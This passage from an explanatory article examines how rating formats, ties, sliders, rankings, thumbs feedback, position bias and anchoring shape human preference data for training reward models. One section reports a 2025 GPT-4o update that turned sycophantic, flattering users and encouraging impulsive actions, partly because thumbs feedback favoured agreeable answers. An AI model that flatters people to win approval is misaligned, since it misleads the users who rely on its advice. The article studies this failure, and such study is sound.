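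Individual answers matched less well than the averages. Kirk and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had given a few minutes earlier. The same model came first in 68.8% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from ranking four models at random. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.57, which means that at most about 22% of the pairs changed places.

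Of the measures compared, ratings and prices agreed most often on the best model, in 72.3% of cases. This is consistent with the gambling experiments. The features of a chatbot conversation aren't normally measured in dollars, so the compatibility principle doesn't predict a reversal here.

People's behavior matched their stated preferences much less often. The model a person messaged first after seeing the opening answers, or messaged most, was the one they called best in only about 30% to 39% of cases. Both behaviors are loose measures of preference, since someone may write more to a model because its answers need correcting.

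### One form with both questions

The correlation of 0.90 comes from HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset Wang and colleagues built for Nvidia. Raters saw the prompt and both responses together. They scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and several other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. Wang and colleagues combined the three preference answers that agreed most closely for each pair, and the resulting preference closely followed the gap in helpfulness. When one response was judged much better, its helpfulness score was 3 or 4 points higher in 93.4% of cases.

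The match was weaker when two responses had the same helpfulness score. Raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of these pairs. Wang and colleagues see this as support for their view that choosing between two responses can reveal differences that a five-point scale misses.

That may be true, but the procedure could produce much of the 45.5% by itself. Raters had no "equally good" option, so a rater who saw no difference had to pick a side. Suppose every rater sees no difference and clicks "slightly better" for a random side. Each pair has three to five raters, and the procedure keeps the three closest answers. Those three answers would all favor the same side 25% of the time with three raters, 62.5% of the time with four, and always with five. Indifferent raters could therefore produce a figure like 45.5%.

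The guidelines also told raters to prefer the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied. A rule like this can make raters agree even when neither response is more helpful.

### Why the figures differ

The headline figures are hard to compare because each measures something different. It is more useful to look at how often one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and how often the formats named opposite winners. Most of these figures are calculations from the published results:

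| | Who answered | When | Tie in one format only | Opposite winners, if both named one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | different people | separate tasks | 45% | 34% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | same people | different times | 28% | 17% to 23% |
| Kirk and colleagues | same people | minutes apart | not reported | at most 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | same people | same form | about 20% | not reported |

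The figure for Dsouza and Kovatchev is a range because they don't report how many pairs were ties in both formats. The two formats had opposite winners for 12% of pairs and the same answer, including ties, for 60%. Since 20% of the direct choices were "neither", between 40% and 60% of pairs had the same winner in both formats. Among pairs that had a winner in both formats, the winners were therefore opposite in 17% to 23%.

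Opposite winners were more common when different people answered, as one would expect if people differ in taste. The other three studies used the same people for both questions, with less and less time between their answers. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 will probably not then choose the second, either because they still hold the same view or because they want to look consistent. The 0.90 partly reflects this, so a developer should not expect it from raters who see the two questions weeks apart.

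Averaging also makes the two formats look more alike, because combining answers removes much of the random noise. Wang and colleagues correlated combined answers, after dropping the 10% of tasks on which raters differed most, while Kirk and colleagues compared single answers from one person. The same happens with other kinds of text. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), scores that experts gave directly had a correlation of 0.85 with Bradley-Terry scores built from people's pairwise choices. The averages in the 1980 survey of parents also matched closely. But Bansal and colleagues combined three answers and still found little agreement, so averaging over a few raters is not enough if the raters are noisy and the responses are close.

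The responses in that study were probably very close in quality, because both came from the same small model. Among pairs with different ratings, the average gap was 1.58 points when the direct choice matched the ratings and 1.28 when it contradicted them. A fourth rater's score for a response differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average, so the gap between a typical pair of responses was not much larger than the disagreement over a single response. Where one response was plainly wrong, as in a worked example with a simple factual question, ratings and choices agreed.

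Close pairs don't fully explain the mismatch between formats. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs that most divided the students, the share of answers that matched across formats rose only from 60% to 62%. This suggests people also changed their minds about pairs that others found easy, or that two students are too few to tell which pairs are easy.

### Random noise or a systematic shift

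The share of pairs for which the two formats produce opposite winners doesn't measure what kind of response won, so it can't distinguish random noise from a systematic difference between the formats.

The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* describes a case in which raters scored the denser response higher but cared more about accuracy when they had to choose. The paper's worked example shows the reverse. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling that was 15 to 30 words long and followed several other rules. One response was short and broke some of the rules, and the other was a long story that broke more. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the story, one because the short response was "kind of boring in comparison". The three people who rated the story by itself gave it 2, 1 and 2, mostly for breaking the rules, while the short response got 4,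 4 and 5.

This is roughly what the evaluability hypothesis predicts. Anyone can check a word limit without seeing a second response, so a broken rule should count for more in separate ratings. When both responses break the rules, raters who see them together may look for some other difference. But this is a single example with three raters on each side. In another of the paper's examples, two of three people chose the first response, while the separate ratings favored the second (7, 6 and 7, against 6, 7 and 5 for the first). That disagreement could easily be chance.

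Response length doesn't explain the reversals. Bansal and colleagues found that chosen and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and that longer responses did not get higher ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred longer responses, but they did so in both rankings and ratings.

An AI model also scored each conversation for traits such as specificity and flattery of the user. People gave higher ratings to chatbots that were more specific, more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and ranked them first more often. Opinionatedness was the only trait that affected ratings and rankings differently. An extra point on a ten-point scale raised the odds of being ranked first by about 7% but made no detectable difference to ratings. This difference is small, and it may not be a real effect of format because the two analyses were set up differently.

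Bansal and colleagues also asked raters to score two responses side by side from 1 to 7, which makes it possible to separate the effect of seeing responses together from the effect of being asked to choose. These scores disagreed with those from people who had seen the responses one at a time on 58% of 500 pairs, almost as often as ratings and choices disagreed. The researchers think that people look at different qualities when they see two responses together. If so, the layout matters more than whether people give scores or choose. But the researchers don't report how often the side-by-side ratings matched the direct choices, or how often two rounds of separate ratings would have matched each other.

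The best sign of a systematic shift in that study was that reward models did better when judged in the format they were trained on, which random noise would not explain. None of the four studies tested the prominence effect, because none checked whether people who chose between responses were more likely than people who rated them to favour the response that was better on the most important quality.

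They also don't measure how often raters change their answers when asked the same question twice in the same format. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a rough estimate. Ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The other 32% includes changes to "about the same", so it isn't directly comparable with the 17% to 23% in the table. But it is large enough that ordinary inconsistency could account for most of the reversals between formats when the same people answer both.

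## Ties, strength scales, sliders, rankings and thumbs

Most disagreements between ratings and choices in Bansal and colleagues' study arose because one format gave a tie and the other a winner. How often that happens depends partly on whether the form has a tie button or makes raters choose one response even when both seem equally good.

### Forcing a choice or allowing a tie

Wang and colleagues left the tie option out of HelpSteer2-Preference to stop raters from staying neutral and to make them look harder for small differences. Even so, the average rating rounded to zero for 22% of the pairs. Once the widest disagreements are dropped, only one pattern of three answers can round to zero: two raters call one response slightly better, and the third calls the other slightly better. The 22% probably undercounts the close calls, because keeping only the three closest answers hides some disagreement.

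People often choose a tie when they have the option. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied about 160,000 votes from Arena, and 30% to 40% of the votes in each of their three datasets were draws. Arena's scoring treats a draw as half a win for each model, which moves their scores closer together.

Tang and colleagues doubted that a draw means the models are equally good. When they recalculated the scores without draws, the scores predicted later votes, including later draws, slightly more accurately. With Bradley-Terry scores on the web-search dataset, for example, accuracy rose from 46.28% to 47.29%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random didn't help.

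GPT-4.1 also graded the prompts behind 3,000 votes. Draws were 1.37 times as likely when the prompt was very easy and 1.35 times as likely when it was highly objective, while the gap between the two models' overall scores made almost no difference. If someone asks for the capital of France and both models answer Paris, the draw reveals little about which model is better.

This is a bigger problem for a leaderboard than for a reward model. A reward model scores responses to a particular prompt, and two correct answers about Paris do deserve the same score. The weak link between draws and model scores is also less surprising than it looks. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) mentions extensions of Bradley-Terry that predict ties as well as wins. One of them, published by Davidson in 1970, gives the chance of a tie as

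$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}{p_A + p_B + \nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the strengths of the two responses and $\nu$ sets how common ties are overall. With $\nu = 1$, equal responses tie 33% of the time. If their scores are 1 apart, they still tie 31% of the time. Even a formula in which ties depend on closeness therefore predicts only a small effect unless the gap is large.

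In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) did find that ties were concentrated among closely matched models. Lee used a different set of Arena votes and measured closeness by how often each model beat the other, which may explain the difference.

Lee's main concern was how many votes it takes to detect a small improvement. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, he gives the approximation

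$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is how far the better model's share of wins is from one half. If a model wins 56% of votes that aren't ties, $\delta$ is 0.06 and the test needs about 731 such votes. If 35% of voters choose a tie, collecting them takes about 1,125 votes.

Whether a forced choice avoids the extra votes depends on how the undecided raters choose. If they pick a side at random, the model's share falls from 56% to 53.9%, and the test needs about 1,730 votes. Wang and colleagues hope that raters will find small differences if pushed. A forced choice needs the same number of votes as allowing ties if undecided raters pick the better model about 52.7% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

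But undecided raters might lean the same way for a poor reason, such as a response's length or position, and the developer would then need fewer votes to reach a wrong conclusion. None of the studies showed the same pairs to raters with and without a tie button, so it isn't clear which of these happens.

A tie button can also combine two kinds of answer. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which proposes a way to train on graded comparisons, the middle option covers both raters who find the responses about equal and raters who are unsure which is better. A doctor who judges two medical answers equally good has given useful information, but the tie is recorded the same way as one from someone who can't follow either answer and so has a non-attitude.

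Developers often discard ties before training, and the shortage of data that includes ties makes it harder to do otherwise. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied an extended Bradley-Terry model but had no preference dataset with real human ties to test it on, and it described collecting one as expensive and slow.

### How much better

For *AlpacaFarm*, a project on simulating human feedback with AI models, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to rate one response in each pair as better or slightly better, with no option for a tie. Workers were instructed to use the two "slightly" options as little as possible, and they chose them for about 18% of pairs.

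Some of those pairs differed only in punctuation. The training counted "slightly better" the same as "better", so a pair that differed only by a comma carried as much weight as a pair in which one response ignored the instruction. Dubois and colleagues released the finer labels for other researchers to use.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, which didn't discourage the option, "slightly better" was the final label for 33% of pairs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the responses differed and HelpSteer2's labels are averages. But telling raters to avoid an option should make them choose it less often, so the share of slight preferences partly reflects the instructions.

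In Wang and colleagues' guidelines, "slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste, when both responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Better" was for a clear difference, such as when both were correct but one was clearer. "Much better" was for a correct response against an incorrect one, but also for major differences in readability and formatting. A label of 3 can therefore mean that one answer was wrong or that it was hard to read. A developer who wants the reward model to penalize errors more than poor layout can't distinguish these cases by the number alone, although the written justification might help.

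The boundaries between levels are also unclear. In the guidelines' example of "slightly better", both explanations of photosynthesis are correct, and the preferred one has better formatting and more facts. In the example of "better", one answer about renewable energy is preferred because it adds information about the transition away from fossil fuels. Two careful raters could read these examples and still give different labels to an answer with a few extra facts.

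Averaging also assumes that the levels are evenly spaced. If three raters answer +1, +1 and +3, the mean is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the pair is labeled "better" although no rater chose that option and two of the three saw only a slight difference. *Beyond Binary Preferences* avoids this assumption with ordinal regression, which relies on the order of the levels and doesn't require equal spacing.

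Strength labels are not arbitrary, however. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 58% of response pairs with a slight preference had a one-point gap in their helpfulness ratings. But the same raters filled in both scales, and another group might use the strength scale differently.

### Sliders

A slider lets the rater place a response anywhere along a line, and the software records the position as a number. Sliders can capture differences that a five-point scale would round away. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used sliders to compare how people judge the same chatbot answers as text and as speech.

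The researchers took 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two possible responses, and had a speech program read the responses aloud. They recruited 106 Americans and randomly assigned half to text and half to audio. Each person judged 20 pairs. Participants read or heard the two responses one after the other and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" (1) to "Perfect" (100) that didn't show the number. They then chose A, B or a tie. After removing people who failed an attention check, the researchers had about nine ratings of each response in each medium.

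| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Average slider gap when the rater named a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
| Median slider gap when the rater named a winner | 34 | 20 |
| Average slider gap when the rater chose a tie | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of about nine raters averaged | 0.74 | 0.81 |

People who chose a tie had placed the two sliders at nearly the same point, so ties largely matched the slider scores. But listeners picked a winner at much smaller slider gaps than readers did. If a developer converted slider scores into choices by counting any gap below 25 points as a tie, more than half of the listeners' winners would become ties, compared with fewer than half of the readers'. Broukhim and colleagues recommend setting the cutoff separately for each medium or, better, keeping the slider scores as they are.

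The voice may matter too. In a follow-up with 30 of the conversations, a more expressive voice seemed to remove much of the difference between audio and text, but the result wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The reliability figures are intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the responses rather than from the raters or from noise. If one rater has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

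$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For text, three raters reach 0.49, five reach 0.61 and nine reach 0.74. The differences between text and audio were not statistically significant.

For text, a 100-point slider doesn't seem to make a single rater much more reliable than a three-way choice does. On Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement in which 0 means chance, text raters scored 0.228 with the sliders and 0.217 with the three-way choice. Audio raters scored higher with the sliders, at 0.315 against 0.157. These comparisons are rough because the same people gave both answers and alpha depends on the type of scale.

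Changing the medium could also change which response won. When Broukhim and colleagues averaged the slider scores, readers and listeners preferred the same response in only 53 of the 100 conversations, about what chance would produce. Some of this disagreement is noise, and they don't report how often two groups of readers would have agreed. But their statistical model fit significantly better when it allowed the effect of the medium to vary between conversations, which suggests that the medium caused some of the disagreement. The winner changed in 68% of conversations where the last message made sense only with the earlier ones, compared with 35% of the others.

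### Rankings

A ranking of $k$ responses contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is six for four responses and 36 for nine, the longest rankings used for InstructGPT. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings are more work for raters but carry more information than a single comparison. A ranking still carries less information than its number of pairs suggests.

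If a rater misreads the best of four responses and ranks it last, that one mistake reverses three of the six pairwise comparisons. If a different person had judged each pair, one misreading would have reversed only one comparison. Because a single ranking error can reverse several comparisons, a developer who treats them as independent will be too confident in the result.

A ranking of nine responses implies 36 pairwise comparisons, but treating them as independent overstates how much information the ranking contains. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so recording one order takes about 18.5 bits, while recording 36 independent yes-or-no answers takes 36. Many of the comparisons add nothing, since a rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C. For the same reason, a ranking can't record a circular preference. It also doesn't show whether first place was a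 narrow win or an easy one.

The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, handles the dependence by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses,

$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the first factor is 0.67 and the second 0.73, so this order has a probability of 0.49. The model treats a ranking of nine responses as eight successive choices rather than 36 pairwise comparisons. It is still a simplification, because it assumes that each choice is unaffected by the one before and that people work from the top down, so it doesn't describe someone who starts by throwing out the worst response.

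The extra work may also make raters less consistent. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) tested this at Google with six trained raters in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*. Raters first read an article and picked the best of five summaries. In the second setting, they ranked as many of the top summaries as they wanted, using a new screen that could highlight every appearance of a word in the article and the summaries. Three raters judged each of the 500 documents in each setting.

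Average agreement on the best summary fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. If all five summaries were equally likely to be chosen, these kappas would mean that two raters picked the same one about 67% of the time with the old form and 57% with the new one. The new task also took longer.

Gooding and colleagues changed the task and the screen at the same time, so the ranking may not have caused the drop. The raters had used the old screen for six months and had never used the new one. Lack of practice seems to explain some of the drop, since kappa was 0.52 over the last 100 judgements. Gooding and colleagues say they can't identify the main cause, and with six raters the size of the effect is also uncertain.

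What raters say about a form may not reflect how they use it. All six said the highlighting tool was useful, but one never highlighted a word, while another highlighted 509 of the 1,836 words the group selected. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees may feel pressure to praise a new tool. The new screen also recorded how often raters changed their top choice before submitting. These changes were significantly related to how much raters agreed, so they could help a developer identify uncertain judgements without asking extra questions.

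### Thumbs up or down

With thumbs up or down buttons, a user normally sees only one answer and can choose not to rate it. The developer learns whether a rating was up or down, but not how strongly the user felt or, unless the user adds a comment, why.

Thumbs data can be misleading when satisfied and dissatisfied readers click at different rates. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 700 find it helpful. If 2% of the satisfied readers click thumbs up and 10% of the dissatisfied readers click thumbs down, the developer gets 14 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. The approval rate among clicks is 32%, although 70% of readers found the answer helpful. Having more readers would not fix this if the click rates stayed the same.

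The best-known problem involving thumbs data arose with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. A few days earlier, OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said that the company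 focused too much on short-term feedback.

Neither account includes a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem the signal caused. OpenAI still considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI also doesn't say that the feedback format was at fault. There is some reason to suspect it, because the evaluability hypothesis predicts that qualities people can judge without a comparison will count for more when they see only one answer. People can easily tell that an answer is warm and supportive, but it is harder to tell that its advice is poor without a franker answer beside it. Thumbs ratings should therefore reward agreeableness more than side-by-side choices would.

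But before the release, OpenAI tested the update with a small group of users, using side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs and usage patterns, and the results looked positive overall. OpenAI doesn't report the comparisons separately, so they may have been less favorable than the rest. If they were positive too, replacing thumbs with comparisons would not have been enough to catch the problem. In both formats, the person judging the answer is the one it flatters, and they may judge it long before the advice has any consequences. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent more time with the model, said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

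## Where each response appears on the screen

Position bias is a tendency to choose a response because of where it appears, such as on the left or right, or above or below the other response. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset may contain some. Response 2 won 41.6% of the comparisons and Response 1 won 36.5%, while the remaining preferences rounded to zero. Among the roughly 7,100 pairs with a winner, Response 2's share is more than five standard errors above half, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

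Wang and colleagues offer two other explanations. Raters may favor the response they read last because it leaves a stronger impression. Or stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, in which case the raters were right to prefer it.

Most of Response 2's lead comes from slight preferences. Raters chose Response 2 as "slightly better" in 18.5% of comparisons and Response 1 in 14.8%, while stronger preferences favored Response 2 by only 23.1% to 21.7%. Position bias could produce this pattern, because a small bias matters most when a rater is nearly undecided. But a slightly stronger model shown second would also win mostly by small margins.

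Response 2 also received the higher helpfulness rating more often, in 39.3% of tasks compared with 33.9% for Response 1. This difference may not support the stronger-model explanation. Raters didn't have to pick a winner when giving ratings, but they scored both responses on the same form, so a bias toward the later response could have raised its rating too.

### Adding position to the formula

Bradley-Terry has no term for the screen, but it is easy to add one:

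$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B + b)$$

Here $b$ is the advantage of the place where A appears, in the same units as the scores. If the two responses are equally good, the scores cancel and only $b$ is left. Treating all of HelpSteer2-Preference as one even pair gives

$$b = \ln\frac{41.6}{36.5} \approx 0.13$$

and sigmoid(0.13) is 0.53. On this reading, a response in second place wins an even pair 53 to 47.

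This estimate of $b$ is rough, even if position explains the whole gap. The true $b$ could be larger, because real pairs are not all even and position matters less when one response is clearly better. If the score gap were always 1, in either direction equally often, a $b$ of about 0.17 would produce the same overall split. An individual rater's $b$ could also be smaller, because each label combines three answers, which amplifies a shared lean. If three raters see the same order and each favors the second response 52.2% of the time, a majority will favor it 53.3% of the time. That would put an individual rater's $b$ nearer 0.09.

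Now suppose the developer shuffles the order, so that A appears in the favored place half the time. A's chance of winning is then the average of two cases:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B + b) + \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B - b)\big]$$

With $b = 0.13$, A's share of wins would be:

| Score gap | No position bias | A always in the favored place | A never in the favored place | Order shuffled |
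|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 53.2% | 46.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 75.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

At a gap of 1, shuffling leaves A's share at 73.0% instead of 73.1%. A reward model trained on those comparisons would learn a gap of 0.996 instead of 1, which makes no practical difference.

### Studies that controlled the order

PRISM-X, in which people chatted with four models side by side, gives a cleaner measurement because Kirk and colleagues randomized which model appeared in which panel. If position had no effect, each panel would have held the favorite about 25% of the time. From left to right, the shares were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%. Only the last panel differed significantly from the first, with odds of holding the favorite 1.19 times as high (p = 0.006).

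Taking the logarithm of 1.19 gives a $b$ of about 0.17 for the rightmost panel, close to the estimate for HelpSteer2-Preference. Position bias alone could therefore plausibly account for the HelpSteer2 gap, though the two studies used different tasks and layouts. Kirk and colleagues link the preference for the rightmost panel to how left-to-right readers distribute their attention. Recency could also explain it, since people who read across the screen reach that panel last, and the study can't separate the two explanations. GPT-4o showed a much larger position bias when it role-played the same participants, ranking the first model best in 44.9% of trials.

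In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each one 15 pairs of answers to a question, then the same pairs with the answers swapped. A pair counted as biased if the worker chose the same position both times, and therefore a different answer each time. Workers did this for 20% of pairs, counting only whichever position was more common.

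Koo and colleagues' human score for order doesn't show a bias beyond what inconsistency would produce. Someone shown each pair in both orders and clicking at random would choose first place twice for 25% of pairs and second place twice for another 25%. Ordinary inconsistency also raises the score. A worker with no position bias who picks the better answer 72% of the time would choose first place twice with probability 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.20, and second place twice equally often. Overall, Koo and colleagues conclude that people showed biases, though less than AI judges did on average.

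Comparing the two directions would give a better measure. If $d$ is the score gap and the two answers are independent, then

$$\frac{P(\text{first place twice})}{P(\text{second place twice})} = \frac{\mathrm{sigmoid}(d+b)\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(-d+b)}{\mathrm{sigmoid}(-d-b)\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(d-b)} = e^{2b}$$

where $b$ is now the advantage of first place. The quality of the answers drops out, so a developer could estimate $b$ from the two counts without knowing which answers were better. Koo and colleagues report only the larger count for people. If the smaller one were 0.15, $b$ would be about 0.14 in one direction or the other, so their results are compatible with a lean as large as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference.

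### Public comparison sites

Compar:IA is a public comparison site run by the French government, where users see answers from two anonymous models side by side. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from the site that named a winner. Model A won 49.94% of them (p = 0.67), and the paper describes position bias as negligible. If "A" always means the same side of the screen, this is the most precise measurement available, and it rules out a $b$ larger than about 0.01.

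Zilinskas and colleagues say the even split is consistent with the "balanced construction" of the released data. If someone balanced the A and B labels while preparing the release, model A would win about half the time whatever the users did. Model A also won 49.6% of the votes in which the site deliberately paired a large model with a small one, so the larger model can't always have been A. But this doesn't tell us whether the shuffling happened on the screen or afterwards.

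In another analysis, the even split certainly came from data preparation. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined 27,734 pairs from three existing datasets, including PRISM and votes from Arena, and report that people preferred Response B almost exactly 50% of the time. But they had randomly assigned the labels A and B after people voted, so even a rater who always clicked on the right would have preferred B about 50% of the time.

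Even when the labels record which side each response appeared on, an even split between left and right shows only that raters have no overall lean. If half the raters always chose the left and half always chose the right, each side would win 50% of the time, and the data would contain no information about quality. Koo and colleagues' design would detect this, because both counts would be high.

The strongest human position effect comes from *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested a code editor add-on that suggests two ways to continue a programmer's code, one above the other. The programmer can press Tab to accept the top suggestion, press Shift and Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignore both and keep typing. Chi and colleagues randomized the order and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. Users chose the top suggestion 86% of the time, which implies a $b$ of about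 1.8.

Users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top suggestion, so Chi and colleagues conclude that they weren't automatically pressing Tab, the easier keystroke. Users who accepted the bottom suggestion took 9 seconds, and they took longer when the two suggestions were similar, which suggests they were comparing them. The time taken to accept the top suggestion didn't depend on similarity, so many users may have read it, found it good enough and accepted it without looking closely at the other. Programmers in the middle of their work have less reason to compare than paid raters do, which may explain why the effect is so much larger here than in chat studies.

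When $b$ is 1.8, shuffling still keeps the models in the right order, but it no longer keeps their scores close to the true values. With a score gap of 1, the better model wins 94.3% of votes when shown at the top and 31.0% when shown at the bottom. The average is 62.6%, compared with 73.1% without position bias. Fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula to these votes would give an estimated gap of 0.52, about half the real one.

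Strong position bias also greatly increases the number of votes needed to detect smaller differences between models. With a $b$ of 1.8 and a shuffled order, a model that would otherwise win 56% of votes wins only 52.9%. By Lee's approximation, the votes needed to detect its advantage rise from about 731 to roughly 3,000. Recording the position of each suggestion and including $b$ in the formula would reduce the number needed to about 1,500. With a $b$ of 0.13, the shuffled test needs only about six more votes than a test without position bias.

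*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), a later reanalysis, took a harsher approach to the same problem. It kept only the votes for the second completion, on the grounds that users may accept the top one with minimal comparison. This discards about six votes in seven, and the remaining pairs probably overrepresent cases in which the top completion was visibly bad. The preferred completion is also always the second one, so an AI judge that always picked the second would get every pair right unless the order were reshuffled before testing.

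### When one source gets the favored place

Position bias does real harm when one source of responses usually sits in the favored place. If a new model appears there in a share $f$ of its comparisons with an equally good one, its apparent advantage, when $b$ is small, is about

$$(2f - 1)\,b$$

If $f$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.13, placement gives the new model an apparent lead of about 0.08, so a developer could prefer it even if the old one would win a fair comparison by up to 53 to 47. If the new model is always in the favored place, the apparent lead is the full 0.13. With the bias seen in Copilot Arena and an $f$ of 0.8, the new model would win about 72% of votes even if it were no better.

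A reward model trained on such comparisons has to attribute the extra wins to something in the responses, such as the new model's habits of wording or formatting. Among the Compar:IA answers that Zilinskas and colleagues studied, one standard deviation more bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning, but only 11.0% higher after they controlled for which model wrote each answer. Much of the apparent appeal of bold text came from the models that tend to use it. If those models had also appeared in the favored position, a reward model could have learned to reward bold text partly because of the screen layout.

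Swapping the responses after raters have judged them doesn't remove the effect of position on their judgments. Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model that reads both responses at once and picks the better one, and they added a swapped copy of each comparison to the training data. This stops the model from learning that Response 2 tends to win. But the same text wins in both copies, so if its position influenced the raters, that influence remains in the data.

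The formula also can't correct the data if one source always appears second, because the votes then measure only the sum of that source's real advantage and $b$. A total of 0.13 could mean that the source is 0.13 better and position has no effect, that the sources are equal and $b$ is 0.13, or that the source is slightly worse and $b$ is larger. If the source sometimes appears first and somebody recorded the order, the developer can estimate the advantage and $b$ separately.

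An answer's position can also be confused with its quality when people are not choosing between models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on multiple-choice science questions whose correct answer was always the first of four options. They chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other question sets whose options were shuffled. The paper treats the difference as a sign of position bias, but people who knew 18% of the answers and guessed evenly on the rest would also choose the first option about 38% of the time. In *PerSo* (2026), people chose between two persuaders, and the correct answer was in second place for most of the items they saw. The paper warns against interpreting their choices as position bias.

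Wang and colleagues could test their two explanations by showing raters the same pairs again with the order of the responses shuffled. If Response 2's advantage came from stronger models, the same texts would keep winning in either position, whereas a position effect would favour whichever text came second. By Lee's approximation, reliably detecting a 53.3% win rate would take about 2,500 judgements that name a winner.

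## Earlier questions, visible numbers and suggested answers

Shuffling two responses stops their positions from favoring one model, but a rater's answer can also depend on what they saw or did just before. Anchoring is the pull of a recent number, answer or item on the next judgement. When someone judges chatbot answers, the pull could come from a number on the scale, the rater's own answer to an earlier question, the previous item in the queue, or a label suggested by an AI model or another person. Researchers have tested these four routes unevenly:

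| What the rater sees first | Tests on chatbot preferences | Tests on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A number on the scale | No known test | Indirect evidence from survey sliders |
| Their own earlier answer | One, on whether raters notice that someone swapped their choice | Hate speech labels, customer reviews |
| The previous item | One, which found no immediate effect | Crowdsourced labels and scores, with effects in both directions |
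| A suggested label | No known test, but one on factual errors in chatbot answers | Several, some with large effects |

### Numbers on the scale

PRISM, the dataset that PRISM-X built on, collected ratings on a similar slider and hid the 1-to-100 score from participants. Kirk and colleagues say they hid it to avoid anchoring, but nobody seems to have compared this slider with one that displays the number.

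Hiding the number can make it hard for participants to record an exact tie. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports 44 cases in which a prompt received two or three identical responses, and notes that participants may have been unable to give them exactly the same score. It suggests counting a response as the winner only if it leads by 5 to 10 points. Broukhim and colleagues found small slider gaps for ties, which fit a margin of about that size.

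The starting position of a slider's handle can also anchor people's answers. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a study of how survey respondents interpret answer scales, started its sliders at random positions to avoid this, but final answers can still depend on where the handle began. Suppose raters drag the handle only 90% of the way from its starting point to their real opinion. If it always starts at 50, responses worth 80 and 75 get 77 and 72.5, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. If the starting point is random, the handle might start at 0 for the better response, which gets 72, and at 100 for the other, which gets 77.5. A fixed start is therefore safer for comparing responses, even though it distorts the scores.

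### Five versions of one form

The most thorough experiment on question order comes from content moderation. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 American crowd workers to say whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. All workers read the same definitions, and each labeled up to 50 tweets using one of five randomly assigned versions of the form. For each version, three workers labeled each of the 3,000 tweets.

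| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
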